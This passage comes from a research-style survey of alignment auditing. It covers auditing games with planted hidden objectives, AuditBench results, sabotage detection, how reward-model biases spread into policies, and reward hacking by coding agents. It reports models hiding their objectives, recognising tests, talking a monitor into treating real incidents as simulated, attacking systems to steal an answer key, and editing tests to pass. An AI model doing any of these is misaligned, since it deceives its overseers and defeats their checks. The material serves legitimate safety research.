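After the game, the researchers compared eight auditing techniques, with the model's objective no longer kept secret. In one, they had the model write the user's messages as well as its own. It had learned not to reveal its objective as the assistant, but its training hadn't covered writing as the user, and the simulated user sometimes asked pointed questions. In another, they had the model continue a third-person account of why the assistant was behaving strangely.

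The third-person version revealed information about the biases in 11.4 percent of samples, compared with only 1.2 percent for the simulated user. But the model also revealed it in 2.4 percent of the texts it wrote from an empty prompt. One of the researchers called that rate an artifact of how they had added the documents, and thought the same artifact might be helping the other techniques.

The sparse autoencoder's success in the game also had a simpler explanation. The successful query was a sentence about AI systems with concerning behaviors, which was also the subject of the crucial documents. An ordinary search of the training data for texts with a similar meaning found those documents equally well.

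The autoencoder did better when the query was a behavior. Searching the data with a chocolate omelette recipe returned only other recipes. But the latent features active while the model wrote the recipe included some about reward-model biases, and switching those features on and off confirmed that they helped cause the model to add chocolate. An auditor with only the recipe, or only the search, could not have connected the chocolate to those biases.

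The researchers later replaced the human teams with a language-model agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that the agent won 13 percent of the time. It tended to fixate on early hypotheses, and combining the findings of many parallel runs raised the rate to 42 percent. Data search and interpretability were again the key tools. The researchers had also used this game while developing the agent, so the results may somewhat overstate its ability.

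Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested whether an automated auditor could win without the training data. In this method, one copy of the model learns to describe an internal state in words, and another learns to rebuild the state from the description. The method scores each description by how accurately the second copy rebuilds the state. The auditor won 12 to 15 percent of the time with these descriptions and less than 3 percent of the time without them, even when it had other interpretability tools.

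Reading the network therefore revealed information that its behavior had not, though the auditor still lost most games. The method also had an advantage over an outside tool, because the describing network starts as a copy of the model under audit and has therefore learned from the same documents. But it sometimes invents details, so Anthropic looks for recurring themes and tries to confirm them by other means.

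### The open replication

In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) repeated the procedure on Llama 3.3 70B. They released the model and data in December 2025, so other researchers can now study a similar model. They started with the same documents, then sampled six responses to each training prompt, counted how many relevant biases each response exploited, and trained the model to prefer the two highest-scoring responses to the two lowest.

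The model in the replication also exploited the held-out biases, but this depended on the training method. When the researchers trained it to imitate the high-scoring responses, it exploited them less often than it had after training on the documents alone.

Another test gave the model several news articles, one of which reported a preference for a feature such as bullet points. It measured how much more often the model followed the preference when the article attributed it to a reward model than when it attributed it to another source, like an academic reviewer. During training, this difference grew by 11 percentage points in the original Claude model but only slightly in Llama. The evidence for a general objective is therefore weaker in the replication.

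The concealment worked better than in the original. The model confessed readily before the researchers trained it not to, but almost never afterward, even when the questioner knew the biases or could write the start of its answers. The simulated user and the third-person account had revealed the objective earlier in training, but they failed too, although the concealment training had not targeted them. An auditor therefore can't assume that a way of questioning that works on one model will work on another with nearly the same objective.

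One feature of a sparse autoencoder still became active when the model added needless decimal places, recommended films or encouraged people to vote, all of which were among the invented biases. The same feature responded to the documents that described those biases, although this autoencoder, unlike the one in the original game, had never been trained on those documents.

But Sheshadri and colleagues already knew the objective when they found the feature, and they did not run an auditing game. In the unmodified Llama model, the same feature responded mainly to chemistry and other technical text, including some about machine learning. An auditor who had only a label based on ordinary text might well have overlooked the feature.

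### Fifty-six models with planted behaviors

To compare tools more widely, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) planted 14 behaviors in Llama 3.3 70B. Some, such as flattery, appear in most conversations. Others depend on the context, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers planted each behavior in two ways, using either conversations that demonstrated it or documents that described it. They then trained each model not to confess, again in two ways. One method had the model imitate evasive answers, and the other also penalized the original confessions. These combinations gave 56 models.

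The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, which investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It ended each run with ten guesses and succeeded if any of them was right. The results for some of the tools were as follows:

| Tool added to ordinary chat | What it does | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 35.5 |
| Text completion with a helper | The model continues raw text, outside any chat | 58.0 |
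| User sampling with a helper | The model writes the user's next message | 53.2 |
| Prefilling with a helper | The auditor writes the start of the model's answer | 51.6 |
| The same three tools without a helper | | 34.5 to 35.0 |
| Petri | Another agent supplies summaries of its own test conversations | 30.9 |
| Honesty steering | An edit to the internal activity is meant to make answers more honest | 22.3 |

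The helper is a second language model that writes many varied inputs and returns all the results, so the agent doesn't have to think of the inputs itself.

The three best tools used only text the model wrote, so behavior revealed more than internals did. But that text came from situations in which the model was no longer acting as an assistant, which is not the kind of behavior the robot method would show to an overseer. One model, for example, gave uniformly positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. Ordinary chat rarely exposed this, and none of the tools for reading internals helped. When the model had to write users' messages, it produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent then made the same claim and usually found the behavior.

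Sparse autoencoders provided little benefit on any type of model, though they did help with one model that was skeptical of AI regulation. Features related to regulation led the agent to ask about it, and the agent succeeded in 8 of 16 runs instead of 1. But two of the tools with helpers succeeded in 15 of 16 runs, and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another network's internal activity, succeeded in 14.

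The best tools helped mainly on the models trained on documents, where text completion with a helper succeeded more than 80 percent of the time. On the hardest models, which had learned from demonstrations and then been penalized for confessing, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the twelve made the agent worse. *AI Integrity* (2026) argues that tests without access to a model's internals are unlikely to uncover backdoors or sophisticated secret loyalties, and recommends auditing the training data too. The benchmark's averages don't refute that argument, because they depend so much on the easier models.

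Another approach is to train a model to report on itself. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a single add-on across hundreds of models with known planted behaviors, so that each model would describe its behavior when asked. With this add-on, the AuditBench agent succeeded 59 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent for the next-best tool in their comparison. The lead may be smaller, since AuditBench's own results include a tool at 58 percent.

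The add-on brought out 16 of the 52 biases in the replicated model, compared with 2 without it. But the model never stated that it was trying to raise its reward-model score, so an overseer would have had a longer list of habits and still not known the objective behind them.

### When an auditor has the evidence and misses it

The AuditBench agent often failed to use what its tools provided. In two-thirds of the runs where it could use text completion without a helper, it never did. One model had learned to hardcode the answers to test cases. The sparse autoencoder pointed to features about the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agent responded with generic questions about puzzles and code. Another model became increasingly peppy over a conversation. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the agent mistook it for sycophancy.

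Tools could also distract the agent. With Petri's summaries, the number of runs in which it found the model that deferred to users rose from 17 to 41 of 64. But for the model that withheld information to protect animals, the number fell from 60 to 37, because the agent relied on the summaries and explored less by itself. Honesty steering made models report faults they didn't have, which gave the agent false leads.

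A person who read selected examples did better in an experiment on models that concealed nothing. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work, for instance by deleting data or breaking code. An automated auditor held about 2,100 test conversations and wrote reports on these models and two harmless ones. A researcher who had helped with Anthropic's real audits then had two hours to identify the saboteurs.

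The researcher classified all five models correctly, whereas the automated auditor's reports and average scores exposed only one of the three sabotaging models. The auditor had flagged sabotage in individual conversations with the other two, but lost this evidence when it summarized thousands of conversations, many containing milder misbehavior. The researcher found it by reading the conversations that scored highest for concerning behavior.

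This is good evidence for showing an overseer a few well-chosen examples along with a summary. But the case was favorable, because the researcher knew to look for sabotage and the saboteurs sometimes stated their intentions outright.

### How far planted objectives resemble natural ones

All of these results come from models whose objectives were planted by researchers, and such objectives may be unusually easy to find. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared the internal activity of 33 such models with that of the models they came from. The difference in the first few tokens of random web pages was enough to reveal the subject of the training. A model trained on false facts about baking, for example, produced words like "culinary". An agent with this information was more than twice as good at identifying the general objective as one that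 could only chat with the model, and over 30 times as good at identifying details.

The researchers suspect a form of overfitting, because every training example shared a theme. Mixing in unrelated text mostly removed the trace but sometimes also weakened the planted objective. Natural flaws arise during much broader training and may leave no such trace.

Planting an objective can also make it harder to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that many planted models had lost some of their general ability. They reexamined 19 of these models with the logit lens, a tool that converts a network's intermediate states into the words they would predict. The tool recovered the planted behavior better from models that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. Another model had learned to answer only yes or no, so it gave no explanation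 when an auditor asked for one.

Some planted behaviors may be very weak. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 smaller AuditBench models, requiring each to show its planted behavior on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the unmodified model did. Only seven passed. If planted behaviors in other models are equally weak, some audits may have failed more because of the planting than because of the tools.

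The AuditBench models' concealment is also artificial. Sheshadri and colleagues reported in a post on the benchmark that, without training against confessing, the models confessed on about 9 percent of test prompts if they had learned their hidden behaviors from conversations and about 51 percent if they had learned them from documents. The stronger version of that training reduced both rates to 2 percent or less. A natural flaw that a model hasn't been trained to hide might be easier to find by asking the model about it.

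On the other hand, a natural flaw may be present in every version of the model that an auditor has. Shenoy and colleagues tested this by planting two behaviors before they trained their add-on. The models reported these behaviors in 8 to 10 percent of answers, compared with 22 to 26 percent when the behaviors were planted afterward. Because there are errors in both directions, the success rates are better for comparing tools on similar models than for estimating how many real flaws an audit would catch.

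### Why the objection applies to policies

Some policies can apparently recognize when they are being tested, which would help them conceal an objective. When Anthropic tested whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, it found internal signs that the model recognized the test in 16 percent of cases, although the model never mentioned this. Such signs appeared in less than 1 percent of real conversations. This doesn't show that the model behaved differently because it recognized the test, and the descriptions of its internal states can be wrong. But auditors can no longer assume that a model that behaves well in a test usually behaves that way.

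Training gives a scalar reward model no advantage for passing an audit, and the score it assigns a text doesn't depend on who submits the text. The possibility of concealment is therefore an argument against inferring a policy's objective from examples of its behavior, but not against inferring a reward model's preferences from its scores.

A reward model's errors can still go unnoticed because nobody examines the responses they affect. If an error affects 1 in 100 responses, ten random examples will miss it 90 percent of the time, and the auditor would need about 300 for a 95 percent chance of seeing it. Random examples are even less likely to expose a backdoor like the "SUDO" trigger. But the auditor can search millions of texts without causing the reward model to change its scores.

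The case is less clear for a language model used as a judge, especially when the judge is the same network as the policy, as at DeepSeek. Such a judge reasons before grading, so it could in principle recognize an audit. None of these experiments tested whether a judge does.

A reward model could teach a policy to conceal information even if the reward model itself conceals nothing. The original model learned to keep its objective secret partly because it learned in training that reward models penalize such admissions. An auditor can check whether a real reward model does the same by using a contrast pair, in which one response admits a flaw in the policy's training and the other denies it.

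## From the reward model to the trained policy and the agent

A contrast pair can show that a reward model gives lower scores to responses that admit a flaw, but not whether a policy trained on those scores will stop admitting flaws. That depends on which responses the policy generates during training, because the scores affect the policy only through those responses.

### Why a large bias can stay harmless and a small one can spread

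The formula for the ideal policy gives a first estimate of how much training amplifies a habit. If the habit adds b points to a response's score and is otherwise unrelated to the score, training multiplies its odds by e^(b/β), where β is the strength of the penalty for drift. With β at 0.1, a bonus of 0.2 points multiplies the odds by 7.4. A habit found in 10 percent of the starting model's responses would then appear in 45 percent of the trained policy's, while a habit found in one response in a million would appear in only about seven in a million. With β at 1, the same bonus would raise the 10 percent to only 12 percent. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) uses the same formula to follow a bias of human raters through training and adds that nobody has yet measured the size of the effect in real RLHF systems.

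The triple spaces that the Skywork model favors are probably harmless. On political questions, they raise the reward by a little over one point. Suppose the starting model writes them in one response in a billion. The ideal policy would write them in about one in 10,000, but a training run that samples a million responses has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing even one, and the policy can't learn from a reward it never receives. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that, for this reason, a policy may never learn some of the biases they found. They still recommend looking for them because it is hard to predict which ones will turn up during training.

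Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give the general rule for a habit that a response either has or lacks:

change in the habit's share = p(1 − p) · (M₁ − M₀) / M.

Here p is the fraction of the starting model's responses that show the habit. M₁ is the average of e^(r/β) over responses with the habit, M₀ is the average over responses without it, and M is the average over all responses. The factor p(1 − p) is close to zero if the starting model almost never or almost always shows the habit. For example, if the starting model sticks to the facts whatever the user believes, there is little flattery for training to amplify.

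The direction of the change depends on M₁ − M₀. When optimization is weak, M₁ − M₀ has the same sign as the difference between the average scores of responses with and without the habit. A contrast pair doesn't measure that difference. Suppose a quotation adds 2 points, but the starting model quotes people mostly in inaccurate answers, and this inaccuracy lowers the average score of responses with quotations by 3 points. Those responses then score 1 point lower on average than responses without quotations, so light training makes quotations rarer even though adding one raises the score. Heavy training could reverse this, because the highest scores go to the few responses that are accurate and contain a quotation. To predict the policy, an auditor should compare average scores among the starting model's own responses, but the same comparison would be misleading about what the reward model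 responds to.

Shapira and colleagues tested the rule on questions where the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they had a language model write 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the error, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions. They then took responses from a different model and used the reward model to pick the best of N. As N grew, the chosen responses agreed with the user more often on the questions where agreement had scored higher, and less often on the others. This test covered only selection among finished responses, and training may behave differently.

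### How much of a bias gets through

In *Behavioral Canaries* (2026), researchers planted a preference for a certain kind of response whenever a document contained a trigger. On two datasets, the trigger raised the reward model's score for such responses by 0.48 and 0.53 but shifted the trained policy's behavior by only about 0.08 and 0.12. The researchers conclude that 17 to 23 percent of the signal reached the policy. This ratio is only a rough guide because it compares a shift in behavior with a difference in scores, but most of the bias seems not to have reached the policy.

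The cleanest way to measure the effect of a bias is to train the same policy twice and change only the reward model. Liu and colleagues did this with their edited final weights, keeping the starting point, prompts, penalty and schedule the same. After 80 rounds, they compared the two policies on 100 new prompts. The policy trained with the edited weights gave shorter answers, which is good evidence that the original reward model had been causing some of the wordiness. Sodhi and colleagues propose a similar test for descriptions in words. Developers would edit one criterion of a fitted rubric, train a policy against the edited version and see whether the intended behavior changes, though the researchers don't yet know how reliably it would.

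Formatting biases pass easily from the reward model to the policy. *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) reports that adding less than 1 percent of biased data gave a reward model a strong preference for certain formats, which both best-of-N selection and further training then exploited. According to the paper, this happens because a policy can change its format more easily than it can improve its answers. Fein and colleagues warn that a reward model that favors the style of a particular family of language models may give inflated scores to any policy from that family, even before the policy learns anything.

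### Flattery, goblins and notes to a reviewer

The best-known case of a reward signal changing a deployed system is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI released on April 25, 2025, and began to withdraw three days later. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and training data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

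A calculation with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a flattering response loses 1 point on the primary signal and gains 2 on the user ratings. If the ratings make up 10 percent of the total, flattery lowers the total by 0.7 points. If they make up 40 percent, flattery raises it by 0.2 points. In the earlier example, a gain of that size was enough to take a habit from 10 to 45 percent of responses. Only the weights differ between the two cases, so even an auditor who had examined both signals perfectly would need to know the weights to predict the result.

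OpenAI also had several chances to notice the problem in the policy itself. Its standard tests looked good, but none of them measured flattery. The small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the test results and user feedback, and released it.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) investigates why ChatGPT began using the word "goblin" more often. Its use rose 175 percent after the release of GPT-5.1, and rose further with later models. The "Nerdy" personality, which users could choose, accounted for 2.5 percent of responses but 66.7 percent of the mentions of goblins, making them nearly 80 times as frequent there as elsewhere. The researchers then compared training outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same task that didn't. In 76.2 percent of the datasets,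 the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the outputs with the creature words.

This comparison is close to the one Shapira and colleagues' rule requires, and it identified the right reward signal. But it would not have predicted that the habit would spread beyond the Nerdy personality. OpenAI applied the reward only with that personality, yet mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion without it. This may be partly because developers reuse a model's outputs as training examples, which passes on its habits. OpenAI found many goblin references in the training examples for GPT-5.5, which never had the Nerdy personality and mentioned them even more often than its predecessor.

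Anthropic saw a habit spread in the same way, but caught it during training. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview in February 2026. The model had begun to address notes to "the reviewer" in its code and replies, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It had also learned to add excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant to encourage honesty. An overseer could have predicted the disclaimers from examples that the reward scored highly. The notes to the reviewer would have been harder to predict, because the model picked up that habit on tasks that did have a reviewer.

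Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. If the framework works on large training runs, developers could track a habit like this as it grows instead of reconstructing its history afterward.

### Policies that learn what the grader rewards

A policy can also learn to look for whatever its grader rewards, instead of learning particular habits. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, devised a way to detect this. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents. In one set, graders reward a compact way of writing loops in Python while another authority, such as the user, prefers the ordinary way. In the other set, the preferences are reversed. The measure is

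grader gap = rate of compact loops when the grader favors them − rate when the grader opposes them.

If the first copy writes compact loops 80 percent of the time and the second 30 percent, the gap is 50 percentage points. In a version of OpenAI's o3 that had no safety training, the gap tended to grow during reinforcement learning. The model's honesty also came to depend more on whether it believed graders rewarded honesty. However, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on the open model Olmo 3 and found no such effect, so the effect may depend on the kind or amount of training.

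An overseer who knows the reward model's preferences can predict much of what a policy like this will do on tasks where it believes a grader is present, and much less on tasks where it doesn't. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) produced an extreme case by training a Claude model on 80 tasks from Anthropic's real training that the model could cheat on. In simulations, the model attacked other companies' systems to steal an answer key. But it looked aligned in tests that had no obvious grader or offered no reward for misbehaving, and the researchers warn that ordinary behavioral audits would hardly have exposed its misalignment.

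### How developers score an agent's episode

Agents have more opportunities for this kind of cheating because they can change the files and systems that determine their score. The simplest way to score an agent is with an outcome check, a program that inspects the final result, for example by running unit tests. It gives the whole episode one score, so if an agent takes 200 steps and passes, training makes all 200 more likely, including one that deleted a failing test.

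A language-model judge can instead read the record of the episode, called a transcript. Its accuracy depends heavily on what it sees and what it must check, as Mohammadi's simulated support desk showed. Real episodes are messier than simulated ones. Anthropic's alignment assessment of four cybersecurity incidents covers exercises in which Claude models broke into real systems because of a mistaken internet connection. When Anthropic later ran new monitors on the transcripts, the one that read the models' reasoning caught the other incidents but missed the worst, because Claude Mythos 5 had persuaded it that everything was simulated. This monitor did not supply rewards, but a judge that reads the same reasoning could make the same mistake.

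A third option is a process reward model, which scores every step. The policy can then learn which steps were good, and an overseer can examine single steps instead of a whole episode. But the reward model can also make an error at each step. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) points out that the exponential in the ideal policy magnifies the odds of any flawed step that scores too highly. With β at 0.1, scoring a step 0.3 points too high multiplies its odds by 20.

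The task itself can be faulty, whichever method developers choose. When Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month in spring 2026, it flagged more than 10 percent of the environments for problems such as exploitable rewards and broken tasks. Automated monitors had already flagged some of the faulty environments, but human reviewers had dismissed the warnings as false alarms.

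### Whether the robot method suits agents better than chatbots

Several assumptions of the robot method fail for text but hold for agents. An auditor can build the environment, as Huang and colleagues did with the merging car, and decide what the agent may change and how hard the honest solution is. The agent's tool calls are separate actions that a program can record and sort. These actions often fall into a few strategies, so the auditor can check whether the examples cover them.

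The auditor can also repeat an episode with one thing changed. Anthropic reran its models from chosen points in the incidents after editing the evidence they saw. Making it clearer that the systems were real barely changed what Claude Mythos 5 did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead with its attack far less often when there were clues that nobody had authorized it. These reruns give contrast pairs for agents, and an overseer can learn much more from them than from the original transcripts.

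However, an agent's actions may be separate, but each can contain any text or code, and a task may be too open-ended for anyone to list the strategies in advance. The episodes are also so long, at 10 to 34 hours for each run in the four incidents, that a person needs a summary of even one example. The robot method assumes that the car does what is best for its objective, whereas an agent may choose a bad solution because it couldn't find a better one.

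An agent may also recognize a staged scenario. When Anthropic rebuilt the worst incident as a simulation, two newer models took severely harmful actions roughly 30 percent of the time, compared with roughly 80 percent for Mythos 5. But the newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what the result implies for real systems.

On balance, the method suits agents better than chatbots when the auditor has a specific trade-off in mind and the agent has no reason to think the situation is artificial. It helps little with open-ended work, where the auditor doesn't know which trade-off to set up.

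### An agent with failing tests

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to make some failing tests pass. The agent can fix the code or edit the tests. The overseer wants to know whether it is after working code or only passing tests, and the auditor can vary the task:

| Variant | Agent after working code | Agent after passing tests | Separates them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy bug, sound tests | Fixes the code | Fixes the code | No |
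| Very hard bug, tests it can edit | Keeps trying or reports failure | Edits or deletes the tests | Yes |
| Sound code, wrong test it can edit | Corrects the test | Changes the test | Hardly |
| Sound code, wrong test it can't edit | Reports that the test is wrong | Breaks the code to satisfy the test | Yes |
| Easy bug, plus a second bug that no test covers | Fixes or reports both | Stops when the tests pass | Yes |
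| Very hard bug, with a warning about hidden tests | Keeps trying or reports failure | Probably keeps trying too | Hardly |

With the easy bug, as on the empty highway, both objectives lead to the same behavior. An overseer can't just count edits to tests, because correcting the wrong test may be the right thing to do. The warning about hidden tests makes cheating pointless, which removes the evidence the auditor was looking for.

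The second bug is probably the best variant for an agent that might recognize that it is being tested, because the situation is common in real work and offers no obvious temptation. It needs a control, since an agent might leave the bug alone only because it didn't notice it. The auditor can run another copy of the task in which a test does cover the second bug. If the agent fixes the bug there but ignores it when no test covers it, lack of skill is not a good explanation.

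An agent may also edit the tests because it is obeying "make the tests pass" literally, so obedience is a third candidate objective. The auditor can ask for working code instead and see whether the edits stop. *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that on coding problems with no honest solution, the model cheated in 37.5 percent of cases, and in 20 percent when the prompt told it not to. The instruction reduced the cheating but did not stop it, so none of the three objectives fits the model well.

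Rates like these are a problem for a method built on single examples. If every run had a 37.5 percent chance of cheating, an overseer who saw one run would see honest behavior 62.5 percent of the time, and might conclude that the agent is always honest. The auditor should run each variant several times and show the overseer one honest run and one cheating run, along with the counts of each.

Auditors can also leave openings for cheating in a larger set of tasks. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes coding problems that have flawed tests and include hints about the flaw, disguised as specifications, logs or error messages. In one type, the submitted code can alter the inputs that the test uses to compute the right answers. The researchers want to know whether a few easily exploited problems, which they call canaries, can help developers notice that a policy is starting to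 cheat.

### What transcript searches and automated auditors show a person

An auditor may have to narrow down a lot of material, as Anthropic did when it searched for further incidents. An agent ran the first search, which covered roughly 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. That search missed a set of transcripts in which the models also had internet access, and Anthropic later found a fourth incident among them. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that matched. The scan found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

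A search like this finds only what matches a sign that somebody thought to look for. The goblin investigation had the same limit, because it began with a word that users and staff had already noticed.

Random samples avoid this limit and work well for common faults. A bug at Anthropic accidentally let some rewards depend on models' private reasoning, which can teach a model to hide that reasoning. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* argues that someone who knew what to check would probably have found the bug by reading 100 random samples of the reward's exact input. The bug affected 8 percent of environments, and if it also affected 8 percent of samples, the chance of missing it in 100 would be about 1 in 4,000.

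Automated auditors create new episodes instead of searching old ones. Petri runs test conversations based on a library of scenarios. In January 2026, Anthropic added 70 scenarios to the library and made changes to make Petri's tests harder to recognize. Bloom, another Anthropic tool, generates a set of tests to measure a trait that the auditor names. In a study of simulated agent tasks, Anthropic (2026) looked for misbehavior in models from six companies. Examples found this way show what the models can do under pressure, but not what they usually do.

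The scenarios cover only what auditors have thought of, so they have gaps. Anthropic's audits before release did not reveal misbehavior as severe as that in the four incidents. Anthropic had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and could not be solved within its limits.

When there are too many results to read, auditors usually sort them by how concerning a judge finds them. This worked for the researcher who identified the saboteurs in Treutlein and colleagues' experiment, but the worst transcripts, like a reward model's extreme-scoring texts, are a poor guide to typical behavior. None of these tools seems to choose transcripts by what a person would conclude from them. An auditor could add that step by asking the person for predictions first, as with contrast pairs.
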